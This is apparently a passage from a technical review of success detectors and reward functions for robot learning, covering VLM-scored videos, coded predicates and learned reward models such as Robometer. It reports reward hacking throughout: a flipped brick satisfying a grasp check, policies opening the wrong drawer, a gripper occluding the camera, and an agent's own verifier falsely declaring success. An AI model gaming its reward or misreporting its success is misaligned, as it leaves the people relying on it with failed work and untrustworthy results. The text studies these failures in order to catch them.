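NeuS-V's final score is an average of four ranks, not a probability. Each rank comes from one of four formulas, which cover objects, positions, actions and the prompt as a whole. For each formula, the system ranks the video's satisfaction probability against those of many other generated videos. A rank of 0.7 means the video did better than about 70 percent of the others, but the video could still fail to show what the prompt describes.

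*We'll Fix it in Post* (2025) uses NeuS-V's results to choose which frames of a generated video to edit, and how. If the same VLM then judges the edited video, an edit can look like an improvement only because the VLM misjudges it.

### Events that no single frame shows

A single frame can establish "is holding the cup" but not "picked up the cup", because someone with a cup in her hand looks the same whether she lifted it a second ago or has carried it all morning. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of NSVS-TL, which processes frames one at a time. It can find "man on a horse" but has difficulty with "man falling from a horse".

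One solution is to show the VLM several frames at once. When Sharan and colleagues used three frames instead of one, the correlation with human ratings rose for all four generators, for example from 0.29 to 0.48 for Gen-3 and from 0.51 to 0.62 for Pika. They did not try more than three because the model's input was limited.

The best window length depends on the event. At three frames per second, a three-frame window covers about one second. If lifting the cup takes two seconds, no window shows both the cup on the table and the cup in the air. NeuS-V's windows don't overlap, so even a quick movement can be split between two windows. A ten-second window would usually contain the whole movement but lose the order of events inside it. If a person and then a car appear within the same window, both propositions are true of the same state, and the query from the three-frame example is not satisfied.

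The other solution is to keep single-frame propositions and use the formula to describe the change, as "not holding, then holding in the next frame". This is sensitive to flickering labels. Suppose a person holds a cup throughout ten frames, and the detector gives "holding" a probability of 0.9 in each. The automaton gives the formula a probability of 61 percent, although the person never picked anything up, because any "not holding" immediately followed by "holding" counts as a pickup. Requiring several frames of each state in a row would prevent many of these errors but miss quick movements.

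Liang and colleagues' shortcut makes such changes harder to find because CLIP detects a new scene or object but often misses a small change in pose or grip. To compensate, they also label the two frames on either side of each frame they keep.

### Training detectors from captions

The systems described so far use existing detectors and change them only by calibration. *LASER* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the formula to train the detector. GPT-4 turns a video's caption into a temporal formula, and a neural network predicts the probability of each proposition at each time step. The system then computes the probability that the formula holds, again assuming that the propositions are independent, and trains the network to increase that probability. The caption is the only label, much as a single verdict per sequence was in Andreoni and colleagues' experiments.

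The three-frame example shows how the caption "a person appears, then a car" trains the network. Raising the probability of a car in frame 3 by 0.1 raises the total from 0.804 to 0.882. The same change in frame 2 adds 0.018, and in frame 1 it adds nothing. Training therefore mostly strengthens the detection that best fits the caption's order, even though the caption contains no frame numbers.

A network could satisfy most captions by reporting that every proposition is always true, so Huang and colleagues also train it to give low probabilities to captions from other videos. A second training signal comes from GPT-4's estimates of whether each event happens early or late in the video and how long it lasts. A third penalizes impossible combinations, such as a drawer that is open and closed at once. On 20BN, a set of short clips of people handling objects, the F1 score was 0.31 with the captions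 from other videos alone, 0.58 with timing added, and 0.77 with all three.

For 20BN, Huang and colleagues describe each action by the conditions before and after it:

eventually (precondition and eventually postcondition)

An earlier method, GPA, requires the precondition to hold in the first frame and the postcondition in the last. LASER instead learns when the change happens during training. LASER scored 0.77 with conditions written by experts and 0.73 with captions alone, while GPA scored 0.74. The correct answers in this test came from a rule of thumb that the precondition holds at the start of the clip and the postcondition at the end, so the scores partly measure agreement with that rule.

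Training on captions improved recognition of some propositions much more than others. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing image-text model on 1,538 video-caption pairs from OpenPVSG, a set of everyday videos. Accuracy on the properties of single objects rose from 20 to 32 percent, but accuracy on relations between two objects rose only from 69.4 to 70.1 percent. In clips from a simple video game, LASER recognized actions with 59.6 percent accuracy after 5,000 examples, compared with 54.4 percent for a model trained on direct labels, although LASER's results varied by about ten points between runs. With only 100 examples, the directly trained model was more accurate, at 52 percent compared with LASER's 46 percent.

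LASER has so far worked only on short videos with captions. The number of object pairs it has to consider grows quickly with the number of objects in a scene, and a single caption for a long recording would give the network very little information about any particular moment.

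## Success conditions written in code

In a simulator, a program can read the exact position of every object, so a labeling function needs no camera and makes no perceptual errors. It can be a coded predicate, a few lines of code that return true or false for any state. Most of the experiments described so far got their "true" labels this way. But these labels can still be wrong if the code tests the wrong condition.

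### The flipped brick

In an early example from DeepMind, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, including 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, which they assumed was possible only if the arm was holding it.

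While they were designing these rewards, one agent learned to flip the brick. Popov and colleagues attribute this to a grasping reward calculated from "the wrong reference point on the brick". Retellings usually place that point on the brick's underside, which rises when the brick turns over. In code, such a predicate might look like this:

```python
def holding_brick(state):              # version A, heights in meters
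    return state.brick.underside_height >= 0.03
```

If the brick is a cube with 4 cm sides, its underside is at height 0 when it stands upright on the table and at 4 cm when it is upside down. In the upside-down position, the function returns true even when the gripper is far from the brick.

The obvious fix is to measure the brick's center and require a height of 5 cm (version B). A programmer could also require that the gripper touches the brick (version C), and that the brick touches nothing else (version D).

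| State | Really held? | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted 5 cm in the gripper | Yes | true | true | true | true |
| Upside down on the table | No | **true** | false | false | false |
| On top of the second brick, gripper elsewhere | No | **true** | **true** | false | false |
| On top of the second brick, one finger resting against it | No | **true** | **true** | **true** | false |
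| Balanced on the back of the raised hand | No | **true** | **true** | **true** | **true** |
| Held, and just touching the second brick on the way down | Yes | true | true | true | **false** |

The wrong answers are in bold. Each repair removes one wrong answer, but version D also adds one, because it stops reporting "holding" just as the stack is nearly finished. An agent that earns reward for each step it holds the brick then has a reason to hover above the second brick. Popov and colleagues saw a similar failure. Their agent did not stack the bricks because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. Another agent learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking, which all four versions would accept.

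The grasp predicate was unnecessary when training episodes started at random points along the path of an already trained controller. A reward for the finished stack was then enough, and the arm learned the task within a million steps. This method requires a working controller or a human demonstrator, and the test for the stack still has to be correct.

Such failures have not become rare as systems have become more capable. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behavior in machine learning and concludes that modern foundation models can worsen the tendency to satisfy a task as literally specified but not as intended.

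### Benchmarks that reject correct work

The flipped brick was a wrong acceptance, whereas recent evidence from robot benchmarks mostly concerns wrong rejections. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent terminal access to simulated robots and asked it to do tasks such as putting a pot on a stove. The agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, wrote its own programs to measure the scene and move the arm. It had no access to the benchmarks' success predicates.

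Chu and colleagues then analyzed 413 failed episodes from three benchmarks. For each one, they read the agent's transcript and files, recovered the success predicate, and compared it with the final state that the agent had measured. In 79 episodes, the predicate required something that the instruction did not mention. In another 19, it contradicted the instruction. These 98 episodes make up 24 percent of all the failures. On LIBERO-PRO, such episodes make up 57 percent of the 104 failures.

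| Task on LIBERO-PRO | Failed episodes | Why the predicate returned false |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 14 | The agent pulled it 62 to 136 mm and stopped before hitting a bottle, but "open" meant more than 140 mm |
| Put the left moka pot on the stove | 9 | The predicate checked the other pot |
| Put a mug in a slot of a desk caddy | 8 | The mug is 100 mm wide and the slot 55 mm |
| Put a bottle on a wine rack | 7 | The agent laid it along a groove so that it wouldn't roll, but its base had to be in a 22 mm band at the foot of the rack |

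Two more failures resemble the brick's. The predicate for "on" requires the reference points of two objects to be within 30 mm of each other, but a mug's reference point is 18 mm from its center, toward the handle. A centered mug therefore uses more than half the tolerance.

In all 59 of these LIBERO-PRO episodes, the agent said it had finished and stated its own criterion. Counting them all as successes would raise its success rate on the benchmark from 87 to 94 percent. The higher figure is an upper limit, since a drawer pulled out 62 mm is arguably not open. Counting only the 17 contradictions as successes would give 89 percent.

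The hidden conditions also affect comparisons between systems. Chu and colleagues replayed the benchmark's demonstrations for three tasks and found that the drawer ended at a median of 156 mm out of a possible 160 mm. A policy trained on those demonstrations can learn to pull the drawer far enough, even though no instruction gives the threshold. In the wine-rack task, only 25 of the 50 demonstrations ended in a state that satisfied the predicate.

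The study covers one model, and the researchers assigned the causes by reading and could not settle five cases. They also examined only episodes recorded as failures, so the 24 percent does not measure how often benchmarks wrongly record a success, as in the brick example. The predicates were sometimes right. In one episode, the agent put a can of tomatoes in a basket instead of the alphabet soup, checked that the can was in the basket, and announced success. The predicate identified the objects correctly and recorded a failure.

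A wrong rejection makes an evaluation score misleading. It would do more damage in training, because an agent rewarded by the moka pot predicate would learn to move the right-hand pot whenever someone asked for the left one.

### A verifier built from sixteen episodes

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that physical tasks, unlike most software, don't come with tests, so someone has to build a judge of success. Increasingly, the agent performing the task builds it.

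In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write robot control programs and save useful code and notes for later tasks. In one experiment, the agent practiced in simulated scenes without instructions or verdicts from the benchmark, so it had to set its own practice tasks and write its own success detector. It saw the real task only afterwards and then wrote a final program, which a separate judge scored on new starting states.

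In the first session of one run, Claude Opus 5 built a verifier to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the verifier on 16 episodes. Three of these were failures, and by chance nothing moved in any of them. The verifier later reported success on 699 attempts and was wrong on 91 percent of them. The agent also used the verdict to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. It saved the verdict in its notes as a fact, which carried the mistake into every later session.

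The run scored 4.6 percent overall, while two otherwise identical runs without that verifier scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent. The verifier may not account for the whole gap, since two runs with identical setups differed by 20.9 points in another of Wang and colleagues' experiments.

The 16 calibration episodes could not have revealed the problem, and neither could more failures in which the object stayed still. A test that only checked whether the object had moved would classify all 16 correctly, but it would also accept an object that the robot had pushed aside or dropped.

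Even three typical failures would have been too few. If a verifier wrongly accepts a fraction p of failures, it correctly rejects n independent failures in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3, this probability is about 5 percent when p is 0.63, so three correct rejections rule out only error rates above 63 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 5 percent takes 59 correct rejections in a row, and ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes 299.

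### Labeling code from a foundation model

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) has a foundation model write the whole specification before training. GPT-4o receives a description of the task, an image of the environment, and a list of the attributes and methods its code may use, such as the agent's position and the object the agent is carrying. It then writes a reward machine, a Python function for each event in the machine, and an English instruction for each machine state. The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current state's instruction, so it can reuse what it has learned about similar subtasks.

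A second model, or a person in its place, critiques the machine and the code over several rounds. Some tasks required human intervention. One machine, for example, had no transition for an agent that drops the key after picking it up. In the robot arm tasks, the original reward values led agents to grasp the object without moving it, so a person rescaled the rewards. For 1,000 grid-world tasks, another language model judged the results without human help. Larger models got better scores, but the scores reflect the judging model's assessment of the code and don't measure how often the labels are wrong.

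Agents trained with the generated machines solved three long grid-world tasks on which every comparison method failed. They also learned to mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world, and did better on most of the robot arm tasks than agents rewarded only for completing the task. These results, averaged over three runs, show that the labels were good enough to guide learning in these environments. The agents also received the environment's own reward for finishing the task, so they had a correct signal even if a label was wrong.

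Creus Castanver and colleagues prove that the generated rewards leave the best policy unchanged if no loop through the machine gives a positive total reward and the final reward is larger than everything the agent can collect before it. Both conditions concern the size of the rewards, so the agent still receives the largest reward in a wrong state if the code for the final event returns true there.

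Some of the published functions depend on the map. In one task, the function for "entered the goal room" checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns, so it would fail on a mirrored map. In another, the function for an open door returns true if any door on the map is open, so it could fail on a map with a second door. The published machine for the diamond task also assigns rewards to transitions that it doesn't contain. The agent learned the full sequence anyway, so the program that ran probably interpreted these assignments differently. A simple script would have caught the mismatch.

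*ARM-FM* reports no error rates for its labels. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports error rates for a related problem, judging whether an agent has completed a task on a computer or phone. In three test environments, automatically generated checking code accepted 17, 26 and 22 percent of failed attempts. When the system inspected the application before writing its checks, the rates fell to 8, 14 and 5 percent, but it reached a verdict on only 70 to 82 percent of attempts.

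Like many hand-written labeling functions, the generated ones read the simulator's internal variables, so they do not work with camera images or on a physical robot. Popov and colleagues noted that even locating their two bricks in a real laboratory would require extra equipment. Creus Castanver and colleagues suggest that a predicate could also query another foundation model. That would reintroduce the vision-language model errors described earlier.

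### What code offers and what it assumes

The strongest argument for coded predicates is that people can read them. Chu and colleagues could trace 14 failures to a 140 mm threshold because it is written explicitly in the benchmark, whereas a neural network has no explicit threshold to find. Code also gives the same answer every time for the same state, so random false alarms do not accumulate over a long episode. A tester can place objects in any arrangement and check the result. A robot also cannot cause a false success by holding its gripper between the camera and the object.

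However, a predicate depends on its author guessing which states will occur. "Above 3 cm means held" is a good rule as long as nothing else raises the measured point, but training rewards the policy for finding other ways to raise it. If the code makes the same error every time, the policy can reliably exploit it, as with the yellow tile that the detector always labeled as the key. Extra conditions can fix one error and introduce another, as in the brick table. Readability also helps only if somebody reads the code. The moka pot error, for example, is in a plain text file in a published benchmark.

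In a simulator, code is still the better starting point because its mistakes are easy to find, but this is only an advantage if someone looks for them.

### Finding a bad predicate before training

Each of the errors in this section would have shown up in a simple test.

| Test | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| Change something irrelevant and check that the label stays the same | Turning the brick over on the table makes "holding" true, and mirroring the map makes the wrong room the goal |
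| Carry out the instruction on the wrong object | The moka pot predicate returns true for the pot nobody asked for |
| Search for any state that satisfies the predicate | No position of the 100 mm mug in the 55 mm slot does |
| Replay successful demonstrations | Half of the wine-rack demonstrations fail |
| Test states on both sides of each threshold | A drawer open 139 mm counts as closed |
| Create many different kinds of failure | The placement verifier accepts objects that are in the wrong place |

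These tests need a second way to determine the correct answer. For "holding", a tester could raise and tilt the gripper and check whether the brick stays in it. This would be too slow to do at every training step but is practical for a few hundred test states.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) does this on a larger scale, for tasks that agents perform on a computer's command line. To adjust its verifier, the study built 35,873 test cases, including outputs close to a tolerance limit, outputs in the right format with wrong content, and outputs copied from a different scenario. It then froze the verifier and compared it with human reviewers on 200 other cases. The verifier wrongly accepted 2 of 100 invalid outputs and wrongly rejected 2 of 100 valid ones. The separate review matters because a verifier will do well on the cases used to tune it.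 With only 100 invalid cases, though, the true rate of wrong acceptance could be as high as 7 percent.

It also matters who chooses the test states. When Wang and colleagues had agents practice on a physical robot, the agents reset the scene themselves and rarely created difficult starting positions. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of one agent's 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 starts a human operator set up.

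Human testers can't imagine every case either, so their list of test states may miss the same cases as the predicate. An optimizer can help find them. Engineers can briefly train a small policy on the predicate alone, then watch videos of the highest-scoring episodes, where an error such as a flipped brick is obvious.

Where the agent can report on its own work, the runs in which its report differs from the verifier's verdict make another short list to inspect. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot-programming agents, records each agent's claim to have finished and a hidden verifier's verdict. If the agent claims success but the verifier records a failure, the cause may be a hidden threshold like the drawer's. If the verifier records a success that the agent never claimed, the predicate may be accepting states it shouldn't.

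## A robot trained against a learned success detector

A simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the drawer above it is already partly open. The reward comes from Robometer, a vision-language model that takes the instruction and images of the episode and estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded. After training, the robot opens the middle drawer more often, but the rate at which it opens the upper drawer instead rises by about the same amount.

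*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a policy can search for a learned detector's errors. RM-VLM's agents had little chance to do this because they learned mostly from recorded episodes. In *CRITICHACK*, the policy produced new episodes throughout training, and its reward came only from the detector.

### The middle drawer and the upper drawer

The robot runs a diffusion policy, which generates each short sequence of arm movements by refining random noise in several steps. The policy first learned from demonstrations of the task. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in 40 rounds of 126 episodes. Robometer scored eight frames from each episode, and its estimate for the last frame became the reward.

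They measured the results using the simulator's record of drawer positions, which Robometer never received. An episode is a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm beyond its starting position. The remaining episodes are "other failures", and in most of them the robot achieves little.

As a control, they trained the same policy on a reward that the simulator computed from the true position of the middle drawer. They also tried RoboReward-8B, a separate model that Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained to score whole episodes from 1 to 5 (*RoboReward*, 2026). In a further test, they used Robometer's published training recipe, which also rewards predicted progress and treats the task as finished once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6.

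Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over three to five training runs.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
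| True position of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point rise under the true reward is within its 3.6-point margin of error. Success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs and in three further runs. These runs differed from the control only in the reward, so the reward caused the extra wrong-object failures.

These figures exclude episodes in which the robot opens both drawers, because those count as successes. Across all episodes, the share in which the upper drawer opened further rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and by 5.0 points with the true reward.

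After training, most new wrong-object failures replaced other kinds of failure, not successes. Luo and colleagues tested this with a second starting policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards. They compared the same test episodes before and after five Robometer runs. An "other failure" became a success in 302 cases and a wrong-object failure in 189. Successes became wrong-object failures in 45 cases, and wrong-object failures became successes in 50.

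The behavior carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and ran the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials before fine-tuning, 24.2 percent after training with Robometer and 10.0 percent after training with the true reward. The success rates, in the same order, were 10.8, 17.5 and 20.0 percent. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer openings between Robometer and the true reward has a wide 95 percent interval, from about 4 to 25 points.

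All of this training took place in simulation, so the trials show that the learned behavior transfers to a real robot. They don't show that a policy exploited Robometer on real images. But Robometer made the same mistake on videos of the real robot. In the trials of the original policy, its scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.34 for successes.

### Why the usual checks pass

Before using a learned reward, engineers usually check that it separates successes from failures in recorded episodes. During training, they check that the policy's success rate rises. Robometer passes both checks here.

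A common measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the original policy's episodes, but only 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone.

The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. The 424 failures consisted of 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, and the AUROC against the others was 0.914:

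0.850 ≈ (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914

The easy failures therefore dominate the result. Training also changes the weights. With the mix of outcomes from the Robometer runs, the same calculation gives about 0.79, even if the detector separates each kind of failure from successes just as well as before.

The problem was worse with the second starting policy. Across all episodes in that part of the study, wrong-object failures tended to score higher than successes (AUROC 0.372), even though the overall AUROC was still 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring episodes, 13 were wrong-object failures.

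To find out what Robometer's scores depended on, Luo and colleagues scored the same images with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores fell to about 0.01, so the kind of task does affect the score. With "open the top drawer", episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those in which it had opened the top one averaged 0.60, so Robometer could detect that a drawer had opened but not whether it was the right one.

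### How training reweights outcomes

The second check passes because the same optimization can increase both successes and wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that rewards a policy for high scores but penalizes it for moving far from its starting behavior.

Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the original policy produces an episode τ, and let r(τ) be the episode's reward. Training looks for a new distribution π that maximizes

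E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

E_π[r] is the average reward under π. The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) under π and measures how far the new distribution is from the original one. The temperature β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a lower β means stronger optimization.

Define π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

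β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals 0 only when the two distributions are the same. The best choice is therefore π = π_β. In other words, training multiplies each episode's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. The share of an outcome c, such as "wrong drawer", becomes

p_β(c) = p₀(c) × (average of e^(r/β) over episodes with outcome c) / (average of e^(r/β) over all episodes),

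with both averages taken over the original policy's episodes. When β is large, e^(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, so

p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (average reward of c − average reward of all episodes) / β].

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the overall average. It doesn't have to score above success.

In this illustrative example, the starting shares are close to the drawer policy's, but the scores are invented, and every episode with the same outcome gets the same score. The policy starts with 17 percent successes, 14 percent wrong-object failures and 69 percent other failures. Successes score 0.8 and other failures score 0.2. The table shows the shares after reweighting, first with wrong-object failures scored at 0.75 and then at 0.85.

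| Temperature | Wrong object scores 0.75: success / wrong object / other | Wrong object scores 0.85: success / wrong object / other |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% / 14% / 69% | 17% / 14% / 69% |
| 0.5 | 34% / 25% / 41% | 32% / 29% / 39% |
| 0.1 | 66% / 33% / 1% | 42% / 57% / 0% |
| 0.02 | 94% / 6% / 0% | 9% / 91% / 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the weights are e^1.6 = 4.95 for success, e^1.5 = 4.48 for the wrong object at a score of 0.75, and e^0.4 = 1.49 for other failures. Success and wrong-object failures both become more common at first because both score far above the starting average of 0.38. Once the other failures have nearly disappeared, the outcome with the higher score grows at the expense of the other. If that is the wrong object, success rises at first and later collapses. An engineer who stops at the second row of the table would see an improvement in either case.

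The drawer experiment matches the early part of this pattern. In the original policy's episodes, Robometer averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Luo and colleagues reweighted those episodes until the average reward rose as much as it had in training. This increased success by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs. The match is only approximate because fine-tuning can create new behavior, which reweighting can't do.

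They observed the collapse in a smaller experiment, in which the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Across the drawer runs of this kind, the growth in wrong-object failures was almost uncorrelated (0.10) with the AUROC between successes and those failures. It had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the failures' average score and the overall average, although there were only five such runs.

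### Predicting the outcome before training

Luo and colleagues had fitted their rule to finished experiments, so they tested it on a second task to see whether it could predict new results, which would be stronger evidence. In this task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube beside the red one that is either blue or a slightly different red. The original policy largely picks a cube by its position, so it usually stacks the other cube if the two swap places.

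A policy that chooses by position stacks more decoys mainly by stacking fewer target cubes. Unlike in the drawer task, the relevant comparison is therefore between decoy stacks and target stacks, and decoy stacks should increase only if they score higher. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second position, whichever of the two reds it was. Luo and colleagues predicted the outcome for each of three arrangements, then trained three policies in each.

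| Arrangement | Average score: decoy / target stacks | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | 0.67 / 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | 0.52 / 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red and blue decoys | 0.45 / 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

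All three predictions were correct. Success rose to 88 and 84 percent in the last two arrangements, so the same detector and algorithm produced either a good policy or a very bad one depending on where the cubes were. Training on true success removed the decoy stacks in the first arrangement too.

Engineers can use the rule as a check before training. They run the original policy, label the outcomes, score the episodes with the detector, and compare the average score of the wrong outcome with that of the episodes it could replace. This takes 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

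However, the check works only if someone knows which episodes the wrong outcome could replace. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all episodes averaged 0.34, so the comparison from the drawer task would have wrongly predicted an increase. The check also covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the original policy already produces, so it would miss any new way of fooling the detector that the policy discovers during training.

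### Scoring a re-rendered scene

Gentler optimization does not solve the problem, because wrong-object failures were already increasing at the first checkpoint. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer scored. After each episode, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, and rendered the eight frames again. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its starting position, so the robot appeared to have achieved nothing.

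This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training with the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69 percent, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the physical robot, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials. Re-rendering the scene without moving anything back did not help, which shows that the reset caused the improvement.

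The repair needs no labels and no changes to Robometer, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back. It also needs a program or person to match the instruction to the right drawer, which is the part of the grounding that Robometer gets wrong. The repair could cause problems in tasks where the robot must move aside an object the instruction doesn't name, because the new images would show that object back in the way.

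### What accuracy on recorded episodes predicts

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy on recorded episodes is still useful. They trained policies on three simulated manipulation tasks, using versions of a reward model that differed in accuracy. More accurate versions produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and success.

Lee and colleagues found the same order on a physical robot. The starting policy moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5 percent of trials and opened a drawer in 10 percent. Each figure in the table comes from 20 trials run after training.

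| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was also less accurate than RoboReward-8B on recorded episodes. Lee and colleagues examined some of its errors. In one episode, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling, and gave the maximum score of 5. It gave only 2 to an episode in which the drawer did open, and 5 to one in which the monkey was still hanging above the towel. These examples don't show how often the model makes such errors.

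The correlation is compatible with Luo and colleagues' findings. A detector that often fails to distinguish success from doing nothing gives a policy little to learn from, so improving the detector raises success. But Lee and colleagues measured only success, and in the drawer task wrong-object failures rose along with success. RoboReward-8B was the most accurate of the 22 models in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, yet in the drawer task it gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

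Its training data already included videos paired with instructions they do not satisfy. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might come with the instruction to clean the pot. Luo and colleagues recommend a harder type of example, in which the robot performs the requested action on another object in the scene.

### Perceived and true success

Vision-based rewards had led to a well-known case of reward hacking years earlier. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects, using a reward model trained on people's judgments of video clips. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added visual cues to help the evaluators judge depth. This failure depends on the camera angle, whereas the wrong-drawer failure would be visible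 from any good view of the cabinet.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of exploitation across 40 manipulation tasks. Their model, also called SOLE-R1, writes a short explanation of what has changed at each step of a video and then estimates progress on the task. The robots started with random actions and learned only from a model's estimates. They reached at least 50 percent success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1's estimates, compared with 7 with GPT-5's and 5 with Gemini's.

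For each task, the researchers compared perceived success, based on the highest progress the model predicted, with true success according to the simulator. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the model has detected that the robot is failing but has not given it enough useful reward to learn from. GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mainly through reward hacking, while SOLE-R1's failures were more often due to weak rewards.

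Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 episodes by hand and assigned each failure a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reports a success that did not happen | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| The model misses a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| The object's state is unclear from the images | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| The scene merely resembles success, as when the gripper is near the handle | 15% | 18% | 20% |
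| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The false successes included cases where a model classified an object as lifted when the view was blocked, similar to the 2017 gripper case. The comparison models date from 2025, so current models may do better.

These results are the best evidence here that a learned reward does not have to lead to exploitation. SOLE-R1's training included simulated episodes in which random actions interrupted a good demonstration. These episodes seem to reduce reward hacking, which increased substantially when the researchers removed them. Removing the written explanations mostly weakened the rewards instead. As with Demo2Reward's optimized instructions, a detector that reports fewer false successes can miss more real progress, and a robot that starts with random actions may then never learn the task.

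But comparing perceived and true success can miss the problem with the drawers. True success on that task rose along with the detector's score, so the task would look like a partial success unless wrong-object failures were counted separately.

### The drawer detector inside a formal specification

Luo and colleagues did not use a temporal formula or a reward machine in their experiments, so applying their results to formal specifications requires an inference, though only a small one for the simplest specification.

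The reward machine for the formula "eventually middle drawer open" has two states, "not done" and "done", and moves from the first to the second when the proposition is true. If Robometer is the detector for this proposition and runs once at the end of the episode, and the reward is the resulting belief in "done", then the reward is exactly Robometer's score, as in the experiment. Training should therefore produce the same wrong-object failures. They would come from the detector's mistake, even though the reward machine is correct.

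A larger machine can help if the false success breaks one of its other conditions. If the robot first has to press a button to unlock the middle drawer, reports of an open drawer before that press have no effect, as with RM-VLM's locked drawer, and a policy that goes straight to the upper drawer gets no reward. Requiring steps in a set order would not be enough in the original task, because opening either drawer takes the same reaching, grasping and pulling. A useful precondition there would be "the gripper is on the middle handle", which a program could check without the camera, from the arm's joint angles and the cabinet's known position.

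Another option is to add a separate proposition for the distractor, as in "eventually middle drawer open, and always not upper drawer moved". This works only if the new detector can tell the drawers apart. Robometer scored middle-drawer episodes higher than top-drawer ones even when the instruction was to open the top drawer, so using it here would penalize correct episodes more than wrong ones.

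Luo and colleagues tested a better second detector, a small classifier trained on 384 episodes labeled by outcome. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score resembles requiring both detectors to agree. Starting from the second policy, this combined reward raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures, whereas Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. But the classifier alone did equally well, so the improvement came from a detector that recognized the right drawer.

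The threshold for such a rule also matters. In another test, an episode received Robometer's score only if no unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. Of the original policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer more than that and would have received nothing. After training with this rule, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 episodes.

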